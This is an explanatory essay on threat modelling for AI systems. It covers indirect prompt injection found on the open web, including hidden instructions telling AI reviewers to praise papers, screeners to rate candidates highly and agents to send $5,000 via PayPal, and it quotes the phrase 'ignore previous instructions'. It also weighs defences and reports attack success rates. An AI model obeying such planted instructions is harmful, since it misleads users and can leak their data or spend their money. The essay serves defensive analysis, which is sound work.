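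Neither article applies yet. An amendment that took effect in summer 2026 moved their start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Both articles are in Section 2 of Chapter III, and the delay covers Sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI used as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The travel company's booking assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

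The two articles require measures but do not mention a threat model. A developer would find it hard to comply without one, because Article 15(5) requires measures suited to the circumstances and the risks, and somebody has to decide what those are. Article 9 separately requires a system for identifying and managing risks. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is awkward, though, since an employee who poisons data they have permission to edit is neither unauthorised in the ordinary sense nor a third party.

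In the United States, the closest equivalent is the guidance that the NSA wrote with partners including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance lists ten general practices, including tracking provenance, deleting data securely and continually assessing risks. It mentions threat modelling once, in a table of things to consider at the planning stage, and does not explain how to do it.

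An organisation could therefore follow most of the list without asking who might poison its data. It might spend a lot on encryption and secure deletion, which protect data against people who shouldn't have it, and still train on poisoned data from a dishonest supplier.

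## Choosing defences for data read at run time

Clean training data doesn't protect a system from what it reads later. The hotel owner, for example, wants the travel company's assistant to recommend his hotel more often. To poison its training data, he would have to open 75 accounts and wait for the next round of fine-tuning. If he puts an instruction on his own website, the assistant may follow it the next time it reads the page. He can ask the assistant to recommend a hotel to see whether the instruction worked, and rewrite it if it didn't.

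Text planted on a page stops affecting an assistant when the assistant stops reading the page, unless it has saved a note. An attacker who wants to change the answers a model gives without looking anything up still has to reach the training data. But planted text can stay online for a long time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found planted instructions on thousands of pages from October 2025 and checked older copies of the same pages. Of the copies from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions.

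### Altered inputs and the small-change assumption

Most research on defending image classifiers against altered inputs limits the attacker to small changes, for instance by capping how much any pixel value can change. The attacker gets a random image and looks for the permitted change that maximises the model's error. Researchers then report how often the model still gives the right answer.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers used roughly these rules, and asked which real attackers the rules describe. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

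| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | A banned visitor disguising his face in front of guards |
| Anything that delivers a certain payload | A spammer or malware author |
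| Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition |

A video pirate can crop the picture heavily because viewers will put up with it. Researchers often use the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

Gilmer's team also tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a leading defence that nobody had broken under the usual rules. They drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle. People could still read the digits, but the team typically needed only six tries to find a line that made the classifier fail.

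Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a hardened model was less accurate on ordinary inputs, so it was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks of the assumed kind.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, not on how many errors exist. A simple calculation can produce small changes that fool most undefended models, and the same change often works on several of them. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that may become useful for security later. Tiny changes are also practical to study because the right answer stays the same, so researchers can grade the model automatically.

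These are good reasons to study small changes, but a high score against such changes isn't evidence that a system is secure. Researchers originally hoped that solutions to this simplified problem would carry over to other attacks, but Gilmer and colleagues say that so far they have not. The phishing pages with blurry or cropped logos also fit the criticism, since anyone could see those changes. Artists who use Nightshade need changes that people barely notice, but they alter training data. A defender should first ask what the attacker has to preserve, then test changes of any size that preserve it.

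### What planted instructions reveal about intent

An indirect prompt injection often shows what its author wants, which makes it better evidence of intent than most tampering. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. One professor defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI. But an instruction to include an unusual word in the review could also catch them. An instruction to praise the paper benefits its author if nobody notices it, so the wording is evidence against the professor's explanation.

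Job applicants have used the same method. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes prompts that tell screening software to rate a candidate as "extremely qualified". Khodayari and colleagues found 48 prompts promoting job candidates, though most applications never appear on the open web. Some recruitment sites also plant instructions to catch applicants who use an AI agent to fill in the form.

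Other cases look like fraud. Unit 42 found an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. It also contained hidden text, written for any AI system reviewing the advertisement, stating that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a prompt fooled a deployed advertisement reviewer. Two other sites contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal.

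### Pranks, marketing and crime on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They checked the matches and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. In the main web crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained one.

| Apparent objective | Instructions | Share |
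|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them output garbage | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted data | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promotion and reputation | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions have several objectives. Marketing and similar promotion account for about 10%. The 13 attempts at data theft and 157 destructive commands, such as deleting a database, seem the most likely to be criminal and together make up about 1%.

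The share of pranks is harder to determine because most would fall under disruption, along with instructions from website owners who want to spoil the data that AI companies collect. Repetition also distorts the counts. One template, which asks for a story, accounts for 1,463 instructions on two sites.

Google ran a similar search in 2026 and also found mostly pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away and harmless guidance for them. It reported that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but didn't say what share each type made up. Unit 42 gives commands to delete data its highest severity rating, whereas Google thought that most of the similar commands it found came from individuals running experiments or pranks and were unlikely to succeed. Google's view of the intent seems more plausible, but deleting a customer's files does the same damage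 whether or not it was meant as a prank.

Both searches would miss a carefully worded email that a criminal sends to one company. The 1% is therefore a share of the instructions on public web pages, not of attacks or damage.

Most instructions planted in web pages don't work. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models that were supposed to summarise the page. The models followed 3.9% of the instructions when they received the page as plain text, and 1.1% when they received it with its formatting code. About 87% of the planted instructions were invisible to human visitors, and converting a page to plain text can make hidden sentences look like ordinary ones. A developer can therefore remove many of them easily by passing on only what a visitor would see, though an attacker who knows this will write in visible text.

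### The attacker that each defence assumes

| Defence | Attacker it can stop | Attacker who can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | One who can publish only on unapproved sites | One who posts reviews or adverts on approved sites |
| Detector | One who reuses known wording | One who can try new wording until something passes |
| Training the model to ignore planted instructions | One whose technique resembles those used in training | One with a new technique |
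| Separating instructions from untrusted text | One who wants the agent to do something else | One who plants false facts |
| Limits on what the agent may do | One who needs an action that the agent can't take | One who is satisfied with an action that it can take |
| Asking the user first | One whose request looks out of place | One whose request looks like part of the task |

A list of approved sources suits the online shop better than the travel company. The shop's assistant can do without most websites, but the booking assistant has to read hotel pages, including one that the hotel owner controls. Site operators planted about 80% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. Most of the rest were in content that other people supply to large platforms, such as job adverts.

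Detectors scan incoming text for instructions and typically discard whatever they flag. They have the same false-alarm problem as backdoor scanners. If one page in 124,000 contains an instruction and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean pages, it flags about 124 clean pages for every real attack. Discarding text can also stop an agent from finishing its task during an attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent protected by the detector PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16% of the time, because the detector had discarded the documents the agent needed. A hotel owner could exploit this by posting a guest review with an obvious injection on a rival's page, so that the assistant discards the page and can't recommend the rival.

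Developers can also train the model itself to ignore planted instructions, by generating successful attacks with automated tools and retraining the model on them. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH found that more attacks don't necessarily make a better defence. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and another 4,282, but the model trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, such as telling the agent that its task was already finished. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of four setups.

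### Separating instructions from untrusted text

The first three defences try to recognise bad text or bad sources. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, restricts what any untrusted text can do:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs, such as prices. This model can't use any tools.
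3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and blocks actions that break the developer's rules about where data may go.

Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant to book the cheapest of three hotels. The program extracts a price from each hotel's page and books the lowest. If one page contains an instruction to email the customer's passport number to a stranger, the program will not do it, because none of its steps sends an email and the attacker cannot add one by rewording the instruction.

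The design works less well when a task's steps depend on the text the agent reads, as when a user says "do whatever this email asks". It also makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

CaMeL can't check whether a price is true. If the hotel owner writes that his rooms cost $40 when they cost $140, the assistant will book his hotel. Planted documents that contain only false claims get past instruction detectors for the same reason. The false story about Donald Trump's death misled DuckDuckGo's assistant without containing any instructions. To defend against false claims, the defender needs a second source that the attacker doesn't control. The travel company could check the price in its own booking system before paying.

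### Why fixed tests say little about adaptive attackers

Suppose a detector catches 99 of 100 known attacks. An attacker who can try all 100 will find the one that gets through and use only that one, so the detector will catch none of his later attempts. The 99% is the detection rate across those 100 attacks, but an attacker can choose which of them to use or write a new one.

Gilmer and colleagues explain that a detector's usefulness depends on who moves first. If the attacker fixes his method first, the defender can collect examples and train a detector to recognise them, but if the attacker can adjust his method to the finished detector, the defender has no fixed set of examples to learn from. They cite other researchers who retested classifier defences with attacks designed to defeat those defences and found 18 less robust than originally reported.

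PIPETTE, a training method from the same researchers who chose the 40 difficult tasks, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. According to Help Net Security, ready-made attacks on the resulting agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the researchers had picked those 40 tasks for being easy to attack.

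An adaptive attacker needs feedback on his attempts. The hotel owner gets it by using the assistant, but someone who emails an instruction to one executive may never learn what happened. He can still practise on his own copy if the company uses a public model and detector. A developer can make practice harder by limiting repeated queries and investigating flagged attempts, but should test the defences as though the attacker has already practised.

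### Robustness figures from 2026

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The number of attempts makes a large difference:

| Model and test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen (February 2026) | 1 | 17.8% |
| Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
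| Claude Opus 5, benchmark from the security company Gray Swan (summer 2026) | 1 | 0.2% |
| Same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat, which also reports that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The other figures are from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The Gray Swan benchmark uses a set of 1,130 attacks, so it may understate how well new attacks written for a particular model would work.

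Added safeguards can lower the rates further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes two, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. It reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. This is a strong result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

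Newer figures are harder to compare because they omit the number of attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figure for that model, which implies that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* gives December attack success rates from Gray Swan's public tracker: 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures at least show that the choice of model can matter a great deal. A company that switches to a cheaper model should repeat its tests.

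### What patience does to a 1% success rate

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost always succeed, but the measured rate for Opus 4.6 was 78.6%. Some situations are probably much harder to attack than others, so repeating an attack on the same one raises the chance of success by less than the formula predicts. The formula is a useful first estimate, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than it predicts.

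The next table compares two improvements to an agent that can spend up to $5,000 of a customer's money. One makes the model ten times harder to fool, and the other limits the agent's spending to $200. The figures are invented and apply to an attacker who takes as much as possible and can succeed only once.

| Attempts | Expected loss with no improvement (1% success rate) | With a better model (0.1%) | With a $200 limit (1%) |
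|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $5 | $2 |
| 100 | $3,170 | $476 | $127 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $3,162 | $200 |

Both improvements prevent most of the loss from a single attempt, but over 1,000 attempts the better model prevents only about a third of the loss, while the limit on privilege still prevents 96%. Such a limit caps the damage however many times the attacker tries, as long as ordinary software enforces it and the model can't change it.

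Developers can limit an agent's access to data and its other permissions, as well as its spending. The travel assistant doesn't need access to passport numbers while it reads guest reviews, and an agent that summarises email doesn't need permission to send any. Limits interfere least with an agent's work when it rarely needs the permission. They interfere more when the agent's job is to make large payments, so its developer has to rely more on separation and on approval by a person.

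Asking the user before acting lowers an attack's success rate, but a persistent attacker can eventually get past this defence too. If users wrongly approve one in 20 malicious requests, a 1% success rate falls to 0.05%, but over 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is still 39%. Each request also gives the user a chance to notice the attack and stop it. Users who see dozens of requests a day will probably stop reading them, so developers should ask only about actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying a new recipient. Asking also works only for steps that the system recognises as actions. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which attackers could steal data without the user doing anything.
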